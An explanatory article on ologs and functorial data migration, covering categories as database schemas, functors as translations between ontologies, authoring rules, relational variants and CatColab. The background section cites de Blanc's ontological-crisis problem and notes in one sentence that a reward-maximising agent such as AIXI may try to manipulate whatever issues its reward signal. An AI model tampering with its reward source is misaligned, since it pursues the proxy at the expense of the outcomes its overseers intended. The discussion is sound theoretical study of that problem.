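# Ologs and functorial data migration: representing ontologies as categories and translating between them

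## Background: categories, functors and the problem of changed concepts

Ologs and functorial data migration together form a mathematical method for writing down ontologies and translating between them. An ontology here is a description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate to one another. An olog (short for "ontology log") records such a description as a category, a structure that mathematicians devised in the 1940s to compare different branches of mathematics. Functorial data migration provides standard ways to carry records from one description to another, given a translation between the two. David Spivak, a mathematician at MIT, set out most of both between 2010 and 2012, partly with collaborators.

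The method addresses the common problem of translating information between two descriptions of the same domain that use different concepts. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) gives the example of an airline with two databases. One has separate tables for economy and first-class seats, and the other has a single table of airline seats. Both record a price and a position for every seat. Moving data from the first to the second is easy, since a clerk can combine the two tables, but this loses the distinction between the cabins. To move the data back, someone has to decide which seats are first class, because the single table doesn't record this. Fong and Spivak repeat a belief that over half of database migration projects fail. The moved data may not fit the new layout or may break one of its rules, and the book offers category theory as a way to prove beforehand that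 neither will happen.

A single agent can run into the same difficulty when it changes its mind about what the world contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the goal amounts to a condition on atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent may well predict better than before, but it can no longer tell which states of the world are good.

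De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent uses a world model, a description of its environment, to predict and evaluate outcomes. If its programmers defined its goal in terms of one world model and the agent then adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined, in which case the agent cannot plan towards it until the definition is repaired. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild motives that made sense only within the old view.

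Some agents, such as Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, avoid the problem of changed concepts by design. AIXI always tries to maximise the values arriving on a reward channel, and this goal survives a change of world model because the set of possible inputs stays the same. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent may try to manipulate whatever issues the signal.

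The airline's case is much easier than the agent's, because anyone who knows the airline can write down the correspondence between its two databases in a minute. For the agent, a correspondence may exist (physicists do define temperature for quantum systems), but someone or something has to find it. The mathematics below applies once a correspondence has been specified.

### Graphs, paths and categories

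A directed graph consists of vertices and arrows. Each arrow has a source vertex and a target vertex, which may be the same. A path is a sequence of arrows in which each arrow starts where the previous one ends. Every vertex also has a trivial path of length zero from itself to itself.

The running example comes from *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010). A company's employees and departments are represented by a graph with two main vertices, Employee and Department. The arrow Manager goes from Employee to Employee and takes each employee to their manager. The arrow isIn goes from Employee to Department and takes each employee to their department. The arrow Secretary goes from Department to Employee and takes each department to its secretary. Three more arrows lead to plain text, for an employee's first and last names and a department's name. Here is some sample data, with one table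 for each main vertex and one column for each arrow leaving it.

| Employee | Manager | isIn | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 103 | q10 | David | Hilbert |
| 102 | 102 | x02 | Bertrand | Russell |
| 103 | 103 | q10 | Alan | Turing |

| Department | Name | Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| q10 | Sales | 101 |
| x02 | Production | 102 |

The company has two rules. An employee's manager is in the same department as the employee, and a department's secretary works in that department. Each rule equates two paths. Writing paths in the order of travel, with a dot between arrows:

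```
Manager.isIn   = isIn
Secretary.isIn = the trivial path on Department
```

The first rule holds for row 101 because both paths lead to q10. Hilbert's manager is 103, who is in q10, and Hilbert is in q10 himself. If someone moved Hilbert to x02 and changed nothing else, both rules would fail, because his manager would still be in q10 and the Sales department would have a secretary who worked in Production.

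A graph alone cannot express such rules, and we can learn a good deal about what the boxes mean from whether a rule holds. Spivak contrasts landline phones with mobile phones. Each has a number with an area code, which belongs to a region, and each is physically located in some region. The two regions always match for a working landline but may differ for a mobile phone. The arrows have the same shape in both cases, and only the path equality distinguishes them.

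A category has objects, arrows between objects, an identity arrow on each object, and a rule that composes any two head-to-tail arrows into one. Composing with an identity changes nothing, and composing three successive arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is composed first. A graph with declared path equalities gives a category whose objects are the vertices and whose arrows are the paths, with two paths counted as the same arrow whenever the declared equalities make them equal. Only paths with the same start and the same end can be equal, and extending two equal paths by the same arrow at either end gives equal paths.

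Because of that last condition, a few declared equations imply many others. Since Manager.isIn equals isIn, Manager.Manager.isIn also equals isIn, so a manager's manager is in the same department too. Using each rule once shows that the manager of a department's secretary works in that department. Every path from Employee to Department, however long, equals isIn, because isIn must be its last step and one rule or the other shortens the path until only isIn is left. The rules do not shorten a chain of managers in this way, so they do not require an employee's manager's manager to be the same person as the manager, even though that happens to be true of everyone in the table.

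A schema is a category used as the layout of a database, with tables as objects and columns as arrows. Spivak proves that schemas and the translations between them form a system equivalent to that of small categories and functors. On this basis he says that "every theorem about small categories becomes a theorem about databases".

### Functors, data and maps between data

A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows. It preserves sources, targets and identities, and sends the composite of two arrows to the composite of their images. Defining a functor between categories built from graphs amounts to sending each vertex to a vertex and each arrow to a path, so that paths equal in the first category remain equal in the second. For example, a functor from the airline's two-table schema to its one-table schema sends both economy seats and first-class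 seats to airline seats, price to price, and position to position.

A functor must preserve equalities, which rules out some maps between schemas. Suppose the company once kept the same tables without declaring any rules. Sending every table and column of the rule-free schema to its namesake in the new one is a functor, since there are no equalities to preserve. The reverse map is not a functor, because Manager.isIn and isIn are the same arrow in the new schema but different arrows in the rule-free one, so the map would have to send one arrow to two.

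Data is itself a functor. Sets form a category whose arrows are functions, and a functor from a schema into that category assigns a set to each table and a function to each column. In the example, it sends Employee to the set {101, 102, 103}, Department to {q10, x02}, and isIn to the function that takes 101 and 103 to q10 and 102 to x02. Category theorists call this a set-valued functor, and Spivak calls it an instance of the schema. Because functors preserve equalities, the company's rules hold on every row of every instance, so data that puts Hilbert in Production and his manager in Sales is not an instance of the schema.

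A natural transformation is a map between two instances of the same schema. For each table, it gives a function from the rows of an instance I to the rows of an instance J. These functions must respect every column: looking up a value and then moving it to J gives the same result as moving the row first and looking up the value there. Suppose the company hires Emmy Noether as employee 104, in Production and managed by Russell. Sending each old row to itself is a natural transformation from the old data to the new. If the new data also listed Hilbert as his own manager, this map would not be a natural transformation, because looking up his manager before the move would give 103 and looking it up afterwards would give 101. Natural transformations can also merge rows, as when two entries turn out to describe the same person. Spivak classes insertions and merges as updates that run forwards along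 a natural transformation, and deletions and splits as updates that run backwards.

All the instances on a schema also form a category, whose arrows are natural transformations. Moving data from one schema to another can therefore be a functor between two categories of instances, and this functor usually has no inverse.

### Adjoint functors as best approximations

When a functor has no inverse, it may still have a best approximation to one, and sometimes two. Rounding is a familiar case. Every whole number is also a real number, which gives a map from the whole numbers into the reals. Nothing can undo this map exactly, because 2.7 does not come from any whole number. But 3 is the smallest whole number that is at least 2.7, and 2 is the largest that is at most 2.7. Both kinds of rounding obey an exact law, for any real number x and whole number n:

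- x rounded up is at most n exactly when x is at most n.
- n is at most x rounded down exactly when n is at most x.

Rounding up is the left adjoint of the map from whole numbers to reals, and rounding down is its right adjoint. The general definition replaces "is at most" with arrows. A functor L from C to D is left adjoint to a functor R from D to C if, for every object c of C and d of D, the arrows from L(c) to d correspond one-to-one with the arrows from c to R(d), in a way compatible with composition. R is then right adjoint to L. Fong and Spivak describe such a pair between ordered sets as almost inverses.

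A translation from one database schema to another always yields a simple operation that carries instances from the second schema back to the first. This operation has a left adjoint, which glues tables together, and a right adjoint, which keeps only what matches. The two adjoints generally give different answers, just as rounding up and rounding down do, and which answer is correct depends on what the data is for.

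### From sketches to ologs

Spivak (2013), in *Category Theory for Scientists (Old Version)*, traces category theory to the early 1940s, when Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane needed a precise way to compare the links people had found between topology (the study of abstract shapes) and algebra. Database theorists began using it about fifty years later. Robert Rosebrugh and R.J. Wood published a categorical treatment of relational databases in 1992, and Michael Johnson and C.N.G. Dampney argued for path equalities in information modelling in 1994. Piessens and Steegmans, and separately Diskin and Cadish, followed in 1995.

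Most of this early work used sketches. A sketch is a graph with declared path equalities, as above, but it can also require a table to consist of all the matching combinations of rows from other tables (a limit), or to be a union or gluing of other tables (a colimit). *Entity-Relationship-Attribute Designs and Sketches* (Johnson, Rosebrugh and Wood, 2002) uses a school database to show why path equalities are not always enough. The rule that each item of equipment goes to a teacher in the department that owns it is a path equality. The rule that no student may have two classes at the same time needs a limit, a table of all matching pairs of enrolments and classes, with the requirement that no two of its rows agree on both the student and the time slot. *EASIK* (Rosebrugh, 2009) presented a program in which a designer draws a sketch on screen and exports it to SQL, the standard database language.

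Spivak's 2010 paper, published in *Information and Computation* in 2012, kept the graph and the path equalities and dropped the rest. It gives two reasons. The older models were complicated, which may have put people off, and maps between sketches do not in general induce the operations for moving data that functors between plain categories do. Schultz, Spivak and colleagues (2016), in *Algebraic Databases*, also identify the three adjoint functors as the advantage of the simpler schemas. The second reason needs qualification. Duval and Echahed (2026), who still work in the older tradition, point out in *Sketch-Oriented Databases* that sketches with only finite limits keep the backward operation and its left adjoint. The right adjoint is no longer guaranteed. The simplification also loses the timetable rule, which a plain category cannot express.

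Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues (2015), in *Functorial Data Migration*, credit the basic model, in which schemas are categories and data are set-valued functors, to Rosebrugh and others in the late 1990s. Spivak's main addition was the attention to moving data between schemas.

*Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2012) uses nearly the same structure for another purpose. It is written for scientists who want to record what they think about a subject in a form that others can reuse and compare. An olog's author labels every object and arrow with an English phrase, and a functor between two ologs acts as a kind of translating dictionary. Database schemas often prescribe where people must put their data, whereas an olog describes how its author sees things. A basic olog is just a labelled category. For authors who need more, Spivak and Kent bring back limits and colimits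 under the names "layouts" and "groupings", so an olog in their full sense is once again a sketch.

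## Ologs: types, aspects and facts

In Spivak and Kent's terminology, an olog's labelled objects are types, its labelled arrows are aspects and its declared path equalities are facts. A type is a kind of thing, such as "a person" or "a molecule of arginine". An aspect is a way of regarding or measuring a thing, such as a person's mother or a man's height in inches.

Category theory doesn't restrict the labels in an olog, so Spivak and Kent offer "rules of good practice". They say these rules are not strictly necessary but help an author write an olog that other people can read and extend.

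### The authoring rules

The label of a type should begin with "a" or "an", because it names each example of the type, not the whole collection. If the box contained "men" instead of "a man", a reader could not tell whether a row of the table stood for one man or a group. The type should also mark a distinction that the author makes and can recognise, and the author should be able to document instances of it. For example, each instance of one of Spivak and Kent's types is a person and a cat that the person has petted. Its author needs some idea of when a person has petted a cat, and adds a row after each new petting.

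Two more rules make type labels easier to read. A label should not end in a punctuation mark, because it will often appear in the middle of a longer sentence. If a type has parts, the label should name them with letters, so "a man m and a woman w" is better than "a man and a woman". The letters matter most when the parts are of the same kind. For example, a pair of integers (x, y) has two arrows to "an integer". For the pair (8, 11), one arrow gives 8 and the other gives 11, and without the letters a reader could not tell which is which.

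An aspect's label should begin with a verb, and the source, arrow and target should form a sentence when read in that order, as in "a book has as first author a person". If the arrow had no label, a reader would have to guess whether the person wrote the book, owns it or appears in it.

An aspect must also be a function, which maps each instance of the source to exactly one instance of the target. Pérez and Spivak (2015), in *Toward formalizing ologs*, call this the most important rule. They give "a woman has as dog a canine" as an invalid aspect, because some women have no dog and some have two. In a database, the corresponding column would be empty in some rows and have two entries in others. Authors can look for such failures by writing down examples, as Csongor (2025), a software architect who uses ologs to design system components, describes in *How do you create ologs?* Examples can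 show that an aspect is invalid, but they can't prove that it holds for every instance they leave out.

An olog's author should declare every fact, including the obvious ones. For example, arginine is an amino acid, and an amino acid has a side chain. Arginine also has an electrically charged side chain, which is a side chain. The olog therefore has two paths from arginine to a side chain. Any chemist knows that both lead to the same side chain, but unless the author declares the paths equal, a database built from the olog will accept an arginine molecule with two different side chains.

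### A small olog with data

Suppose an author wants to record how people are related to their parents. The aspect "has as mother" connects the type "a person" to the type "a woman". An aspect is a function, so it can't give both parents as two separate results. The author can instead make a type whose instances are pairs (w, m) of a woman w and a man m, with an aspect that sends each person to their pair of parents. Another aspect picks the woman out of each pair, so the olog then has two paths from "a person" to "a woman".

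```
a person       -- has as parents -->  a pair (w, m)
a pair (w, m)  -- yields as w    -->  a woman
a person       -- has as mother  -->  a woman

Fact:  has as parents . yields as w  =  has as mother
```

Spivak and Kent fill this olog with the following instances.

| a person | has as parents | has as mother |
|---|---|---|
| Cain | (Eve, Adam) | Eve |
| Abel | (Eve, Adam) | Eve |
| Chelsey | (Hillary, Bill) | Hillary |

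| a pair (w, m) | yields as w |
|---|---|
| (Eve, Adam) | Eve |
| (Hillary, Bill) | Hillary |
| (Margaret, Samuel) | Margaret |
| (Emily, Kris) | Emily |

The fact holds for all three people. For example, Cain's parents are (Eve, Adam), the woman in that pair is Eve, and Eve is also the entry for Cain's mother. If the entry for Abel's mother were changed to Steve, the path through his parents would still give Eve, but the direct arrow would give Steve. The fact would then fail, and the tables would no longer be an instance of the olog.

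A fact only requires that the entries agree with each other. If someone changed Abel's parents to (Hillary, Bill) and his mother to Hillary, both paths would give Hillary and the tables would satisfy the fact, even though Abel's parents in Genesis are Adam and Eve.

Pérez and Spivak give a formula for reading facts aloud, which helps an olog's author notice false ones. For any person x, the formula follows one path to a result y₁ and the other to a result y₂, then asserts that y₁ and y₂ are the same. They try it on two paths from a person to a house number, one through the person's address and the other through the most affluent residence in the person's city. The resulting statement is that everyone has the same house number as the most affluent residence in their city, which is false, so they don't declare it as a fact.

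### Relations and comparisons

Many ordinary statements do not describe functions. "A person has a child" does not, because some people have no children and others have several. Changing the target to "a set of children" makes the aspect a function, because every person has exactly one such set, possibly empty. The olog would then need some way to connect each set to the individual children in it.

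Spivak and Kent prefer to turn the relation into a type. The olog's author makes a box for "a pair (p, c) where p is a person and c is a child of p", with one arrow to the parent and another to the child. Eve appears in two rows, (Eve, Cain) and (Eve, Abel), and a childless person appears in none. The same method works for relations among three or more things, such as a paper, one of its authors and the journal that published it. It also works for verbs. "John is going to Boston by bus" becomes an instance of a type "Go", with functions that give the traveller, the vehicle and the destination.

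Comparisons need more types. To record that a truck weighs more than a car, an author following Spivak and Kent's approach can use two types of pairs: "a pair (t, c) where t is a truck and c is a car" and "a pair (x, y) where x and y are physical objects and x weighs more than y". An arrow from the first type to the second sends each truck-and-car pair to a pair of objects in which the first weighs more. Two facts then ensure that x is t and y is c, each regarded as a physical object. Without these facts, the arrow could send (t, c) to an unrelated pair, such as a piano and a teacup.

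This olog is a stronger claim than the English sentence. People accept that trucks weigh more than cars even if they know of a small truck lighter than a large car. The olog doesn't allow even one such pair in the table, because the arrow would have nothing to map it to.

### Layouts and groupings

A basic olog does not require a type of pairs to contain every pair, even if its label suggests that it does. Someone could therefore easily cheat by leaving the awkward pair out of the truck olog's table. The table of couples above has the same gap, since (Eve, Bill) is missing even though Eve is a woman and Bill is a man.

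A layout (a limit) closes the gap. Its instances are all the ways of choosing one instance from each of several types so that the choices fit together. If every combination is allowed, the layout is a product. Spivak and Kent give the product of "a number between 1 and 10" and "a letter between x and z", which has 30 instances. Declaring the type of couples in the parents olog to be a product would require 16 rows, one for each pairing of the four women and four men in the tables.

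A pullback is a layout with a condition. Given functions f from B to D and g from C to D, their pullback is

```
{ (b, c)  :  b is in B,  c is in C,  and  f(b) = g(c) }
```

Suppose B is the set of dogs, C the set of women and D the set of people, where f takes each dog to its owner and g regards each woman as a person. The pullback is the set of dogs whose owner is a woman. Authors can also use pullbacks to define concepts. For example, a pencil is a writing implement whose writing material is graphite. These definitions can be chained. Suppose a phone with a bad battery is defined as a pullback, and a bad battery is itself defined as a pullback, as a battery that stays charged for less than an hour. A theorem about pullbacks then gives a direct definition of such a phone as one whose battery stays charged for less than an hour.

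A grouping (a colimit) combines types by putting their instances together. Grouping the ten numbers with the three letters gives 13 instances. The simplest kind of grouping is a coproduct, which keeps the sources separate even where they overlap, so a coproduct of animals that fly and animals that swim contains every duck twice. A pushout is a grouping that treats chosen instances as the same. Spivak and Kent use one to combine the cells in an arm with the cells in a torso, counting the shoulder cells, which belong to both, only once. An author can also use layouts and groupings to declare that a type is empty or has one instance, or that different inputs to an aspect always give different results. Leem's *Categorical design for encoding rule-based text* applies the same tools to building codes, using pullbacks for "and" and pushouts for "or".

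Factorials show how much these additions allow. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of a positive number n is n times the factorial of n − 1. Spivak and Kent express this with five types, which have shorter names here:

```
zero, positive, result
natural  =  zero or positive                     (a grouping)
pair     =  a positive number and a result       (a layout)

dec:    positive -> natural      takes n to n - 1
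start:  zero     -> result       takes 0 to 1
mult:   pair     -> result       multiplies the two parts
s:      positive -> pair
f:      natural  -> result       the factorial
```

Two facts determine the arrow s, which must take n to the pair (n, f(n − 1)). Two more determine f, which must agree with "start" on zero and with "s then mult" on every positive number. For the factorial of 3, s gives the pair (3, f(2)) and mult multiplies its entries, so f(3) is 3 times f(2). Likewise, f(2) is 2 times f(1), and f(1) is 1 times f(0). Since f(0) is 1, f(3) is 6.

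The grouping is needed to guarantee that every natural number is either zero or positive, so that the facts about f cover every case. The layout guarantees exactly one pair for each combination of a number and a result, so "mult" cannot give two different answers for 3 times 2. An author can follow this example to write down any primitive recursive function, which is roughly one that a computer can calculate with loops whose length is known in advance. Spivak and Kent left open whether ologs could express everything that a computer can calculate.

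### Labels, structure and the author's world-view

The factorial olog can also compute functions other than the factorial. If "start" takes 0 to 0 and "mult" adds instead of multiplying, every fact still holds and f(4) becomes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Spivak and Kent also reinterpret the types as the roots and other nodes of a set of trees, so that f gives the height of each node. The label "multiplies the two parts" doesn't rule out either interpretation, because the theorems and checks use only the structure (the types, arrows, facts, layouts and groupings). The labels give the intended meaning, and only a reader can apply them.

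An early definition of an instance did not depend on the labels, so any tables with the right structure counted. One could list moons under "a person" and planets under "a woman", provided the facts held. Pérez and Spivak object to this and define an olog as a category together with a "linguistic structure", which consists of the labels and a set of authors who endorse them. To endorse a noun phrase, an author must make the distinction it refers to and be able to document examples. To endorse a sentence as an aspect, the author must be willing to declare it a function and understand how the examples correspond. Tables then count as instances only if they conform to both the labels and the structure.

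This makes meaning part of the definition, but a computer still cannot check it. A program can confirm that two paths agree on every row, but not that the rows under "a person" represent people. Nor can it confirm that a translation between ologs matches the right concepts, since a functor can preserve every fact and still match the wrong ones.

Authors also disagree about concepts, as Spivak and Kent warn near the start of their paper. In their example, person B writes an olog in which every marriage has a man and a woman. Person A considers it wrong because A thinks that some marriages are between two men or two women. Spivak and Kent treat this as a discrepancy between world-views, not a defect in the olog. The rules ensure that an olog is structurally sound, but not that it "correctly reflects reality". Similarly, "a mechanical pencil uses a piece of lead" is not a function for most people,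 but it is a valid aspect for an author who believes that every mechanical pencil uses exactly one piece.

An author may find that a record does not fit their olog. B, for example, cannot record a marriage between two women, because one column requires a man. B could change the olog or refuse to count the record as a marriage, and the formalism permits either. An olog can therefore be inconsistent with a set of records, but the mathematics has no definition of a false olog, so an olog's accuracy has to be judged by other means.

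### RDF, semantic networks and OWL

Several older systems also represent knowledge as things joined by links. RDF, a standard for data on the web, stores information as a graph. Spivak and Kent say its main limitation is that it lacks path equalities. An RDF schema can include parents and mothers, but it cannot express the fact that a person's female parent is their mother. Translation into RDF is still possible, and Spivak had earlier shown how to convert a categorical database into RDF.

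Semantic networks, or concept maps, look the most like ologs. Their links can be any relation, so "a father has a child" is acceptable. They also generally lack path equalities, and Spivak and Kent argue that this makes them brittle, because changing one of two linked networks may break the link. They say one can often add new types and aspects to an olog and use facts to connect them to the old ones, which keep their meaning. This is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it on real networks.

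Ologs are harder to compare with OWL, the Web Ontology Language. Spivak and Kent acknowledge that OWL can express many more constraints than RDF, and that they have not compared its power with that of ologs. Patterson (2017), in *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations*, explains that OWL is a description logic, one of a family of languages that restrict first-order logic so that a computer can always decide what follows from what. OWL can express that one kind of thing is included in another, that two kinds are disjoint, or that each thing of some kind has at most n links to things of another kind. One widely used feature is a rule that a chain of relations implies a single relation, which is allowed as long as such rules do not form a cycle. This covers part of what a fact does, but a fact can equate two paths of any length.

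OWL and ologs also handle meaningless questions differently. Suppose only people can be friends, and someone asks whether two companies are friends. In OWL, the answer would be no. In an olog with types, nobody can pose the question, because the relation runs only between people. Patterson thinks this could prevent mistakes in large ontologies. The Gene Ontology has tens of thousands of concepts, many of them disjoint, and in a description logic somebody has to record each disjointness.

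### Relational ologs

Turning every relation into a type works but is awkward when most statements are about relations. Patterson's relational ologs allow any relation as an arrow. An arrow from X to Y stands for a set of pairs, and a path R.S relates x to z if R relates x to some y and S relates that y to z. For functions, this is ordinary composition.

The author lists some basic types, basic relations and inclusions. An inclusion R ⇒ S means that whenever R relates two things, S relates them too. The author can also reverse a relation or take the intersection of two. The full definition is "a finitely presented bicategory of relations", where "bicategory" refers to the extra layer of inclusions between arrows.

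Patterson illustrates this with a small social network. "Friend of" is included in "knows", and "knows" is included in its own reverse, since if Alice knows Bob then Bob presumably knows Alice. A frenemy is someone in the intersection of "friend of" and "enemy of". For families, "parent of" is included in "ancestor of", and an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor. It follows that a grandparent is an ancestor:

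```
grandparent of  =  parent of . parent of
               =>  ancestor of . ancestor of
               =>  ancestor of
```

Functions can still be expressed as relations that satisfy two equations. The first requires that applying the relation and then copying the result give the same pairs as copying the input and then applying the relation to each copy. "Has as mother" satisfies this equation, but "has as child" does not. Applying "has as child" to Eve and copying the result gives (Cain, Cain) or (Abel, Abel), while applying it to two copies of Eve can also give (Cain, Abel). The first equation therefore rules out relations that give an input more than one result, and the second, which is similar, rules out relations that give an input no result.

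Relational ologs are closer to description logic than the original ologs are. Patterson proves that relational ologs are equivalent to a fragment of first-order logic with types, "and", "there exists" and equality. An author using the basic version cannot declare "friend of" and "enemy of" to be disjoint, or define "parent of" as the union of "mother of" and "father of", but an extension allows both. The basic version also cannot limit "ancestor of" to people linked by a chain of parents, so a table may list someone as an ancestor without such a chain.

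The biggest drawback of relational ologs concerns moving data. A translation between ordinary ologs gives a backward operation on data and two adjoints to it. Patterson found an obvious counterpart of the backward operation for relational ologs, but left open whether the adjoints have counterparts. Five years later, Lambert (2022) still found the answer unclear in *Data Operations are Functorial Semantics*. An author who adopts relations for convenience may therefore lose some of the data operations that made categories attractive for databases.

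### Double-categorical ologs and CatColab

Lambert uses a double category to represent both functions and relations. Ordinary arrows stand for functions, "proarrows" for relations, and "cells" for implications between relations. The examples come from the television series *Stargate*, in which aliens called System Lords have chief warriors called First Primes. If "has as First Prime" is a function, every System Lord must have exactly one First Prime. A relation also allows for a System Lord who is between First Primes or has had several.

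A construction called a tabulator converts a relation into the type of all related pairs, with an arrow to each of the two types being related. In the parent-and-child olog, the author had to build this type by hand. Under a further condition, converting the type back gives the original relation. Converting a type into a relation and back may not return the same type, so the choice between using a type and using a relation still has some consequences.

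Lambert also shows that a double-categorical olog has enough structure for common database queries, such as selecting columns, filtering rows or joining two tables, without translating between schemas. In one example, a table of five people's skills joined to a table of three people's teams gives three rows, because two of the five have no team. Lambert had not yet worked out the outer join, which would keep those two people and fill the gaps with placeholders.

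| System | What a link can be | What an author can state about links |
|---|---|---|
| RDF | a relation | no path equalities |
| Semantic network | a relation | generally no path equalities |
| OWL | a relation | inclusions, disjointness and numerical limits |
| Basic olog | a function | path equalities |
| Olog with layouts and groupings | a function | path equalities, and types defined by limits and colimits |
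| Relational olog | a relation | inclusions, equalities and intersections |
| Double-categorical olog | a function or a relation | path equalities for functions, implications between relations |

*From data to concepts via wiring diagrams* (2025) extends ologs to concepts that involve a before and an after, using diagrams whose nodes take their labels from an olog. The Topos Institute, a research non-profit, develops CatColab, an online program in which people build formal models together. According to *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), CatColab is based on "double categorical doctrines", a related use of double categories.

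CatColab users can now build models out of other models. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced this feature in January for the simpler logics only. In the announcement's example, two copies of a schema for graphs share their vertices, which gives a schema for graphs with edges of two colours. By June, all of CatColab's logics supported such combinations, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026). That release also included a first demonstration that turns a diagram over a schema into tables of data.

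Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame* (2026) uses a public sample of American flight itineraries to show how a fact might be used in practice. The data has three tables. A coupon is a single flight, a market is one direction of a journey, and a ticket covers the whole itinerary. Each coupon links to its market and its ticket, and each market links to its ticket. The natural fact is that a coupon's ticket is the same as its market's ticket. When a user adds this equation to the schema, CatColab checks it against every row. If it holds, the user can delete the direct link from coupon to ticket, because the program can recover it through the market.

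Language models were good at suggesting constraints of this kind for the flight data. Many, but not all, of their suggestions held when the program checked them. The program cannot check what the airline industry means by "coupon" or "market" this way, so it encourages users to write the meanings down in plain English.

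## Translating one ontology into another

Two people who describe the same domain with different ologs can share data and conclusions once they agree how their concepts correspond. A translation records such an agreement. It is a functor from one olog to the other, and Spivak defines it in terms of the underlying graphs. A translation F from an olog C to an olog D must meet these conditions:

- F sends each type in C to a type in D.
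- F sends each aspect in C to a path in D. If the aspect goes from X to Y, the path goes from F(X) to F(Y).
- If p = q is a fact in C, then F(p) = F(q) is a fact in D.

Here F(p) is the path formed by replacing each aspect in p with its translation and joining the pieces. D's author need not have declared F(p) = F(q), as long as it follows from the facts they did declare. Anyone checking a translation only has to check C's declared facts, because the translation of a derived fact follows from the translations of the facts it was derived from.

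An aspect can go to a path of several steps when D's author records something in between that C's author skips. It can also go to a trivial path, which has no steps. In one of Spivak's examples, a database has two tables about the same people, each with a column that points to the matching row in the other. A translation into a database with a single table sends both tables to that table and both linking columns to its trivial path. Two translations count as the same if they agree on every type and send each aspect to paths that are equal in D, even if the paths have different steps.

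### Landlines and mobile phones

Spivak's contrast between landline and mobile phones can be turned into a translation that works and one that fails. Suppose an ambulance service uses this olog to find callers:

```
a landline      -- has          -->  a phone number
a phone number  -- starts with  -->  an area code
an area code    -- covers       -->  a region
a landline      -- is in        -->  a region

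Fact:  has . starts with . covers  =  is in
```

The phone company's olog is more detailed. It has a type "a line" with the same three-step path through the phone number to a region, but it has no aspect "is in". Instead, it records where each line begins and ends:

```
a line       -- runs from  -->  an exchange
an exchange  -- serves     -->  a region
a line       -- ends at    -->  an address
an address   -- lies in    -->  a region

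Facts:  has . starts with . covers  =  runs from . serves
        ends at . lies in           =  runs from . serves
```

A translation from the ambulance service's olog to the company's can send "a landline" to "a line", "is in" to the path "ends at . lies in", and everything else to its namesake. The ambulance service's fact then becomes

```
has . starts with . covers  =  ends at . lies in
```

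The company never declared this equation, but both sides equal "runs from . serves", so it follows from the two facts the company did declare, and the translation is valid.

Suppose a mobile operator's olog looks just like the ambulance service's, except that it has no facts and has "a mobile phone" instead of "a landline". The obvious map sends each type and aspect to its counterpart, which turns the ambulance service's fact into the claim that every mobile phone is in the region of its area code. That claim isn't a fact in the operator's olog, so the map isn't a translation. The operator is right to leave it out, since someone with a Boston number may well be in Chicago.

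### Sowa's four moves

The ambulance service could still move to mobile phones if it first deleted the fact from its olog. Spivak and Kent take a classification of such changes from John Sowa, a computer scientist who worked on knowledge representation. Contraction deletes facts from an olog, and expansion adds them. Revision deletes some facts and then adds others. Analogy systematically renames the types and aspects, so the facts are expressed in a different vocabulary.

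Dropping the fact about area codes is a contraction, and then renaming "a landline" to "a mobile phone" is an analogy. If the company in Spivak's employee database first kept its tables without any rules, adding the rules about managers and secretaries was an expansion. If it later replaces the rule that managers work in the same department as their employees with a rule that anyone who manages other people is their own manager, that is a revision. According to Sowa, the methods logicians use to revise beliefs are also moves of this kind.

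Only analogy changes the vocabulary, so an agent like de Blanc's, which replaces classical physics with quantum physics, would need analogy. But analogy as Spivak and Kent define it requires a counterpart for every old type, and contraction removes only facts. None of the four moves lets an author discard a type, as chemists did with phlogiston. An author who needs to discard one can translate only the part of the old olog that still has counterparts.

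### Why truth survives a change of vocabulary

Given a translation F from C to D, C's author can look at data on D as if it were data on C. The rows of a type X are the rows that D's data has for F(X). To look up an aspect f of a row, C's author follows the path F(f) in D's tables. Spivak and Kent state a basic result about data seen in this way. For any data J on D, and any two paths p and q in C with the same start and the same end:

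```
J seen through F satisfies  p = q
                exactly when
J satisfies  F(p) = F(q)
```

The proof is short. Write J_F for J seen through F.

1. By definition, looking up an aspect f in J_F means following F(f) in J.
2. Following a path p in J_F means looking up its aspects one after another. In J, this means following the translations of those aspects one after another, which is the same as following F(p).
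3. The same holds for q. The equation p = q in J_F and the equation F(p) = F(q) in J therefore compare the same two functions, so either both hold or both fail.

Spivak and Kent state the result for maps that send each aspect to a single aspect, but the argument works equally well for paths. It also works if F breaks some facts, so the failed map from landlines to mobile phones can serve as an example. Suppose the operator has two phones on record:

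| a mobile phone | region its area code covers | region it is in |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Boston | Boston |
| M2 | Boston | Chicago |

Under the map, these tables list M1 and M2 as landlines. The ambulance service's fact fails for M2, because one path leads to Boston and the other to Chicago. The translated fact, that every mobile phone is in the region of its area code, fails for M2 for the same reason. If M2's owner goes home to Boston and the operator updates the table, both facts hold.

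When F is a translation, it sends every fact in C to a fact in D, which holds in every instance of D. By the result above, every instance of D seen through F then satisfies all of C's facts. The ambulance service can read the phone company's tables as its own without rechecking the fact about area codes. This also makes it safe to move data using a translation, and it will matter later for an agent that wants to keep a goal after changing its world model.

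The result comes from institution theory, which Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall introduced in the late 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, computer scientists were then using a growing number of logics to specify programs, and Goguen and Burstall wanted to develop the parts of the theory that did not depend on the choice of logic. Goguen said the name was partly a joke about the conferences and user groups forming around each formalism.

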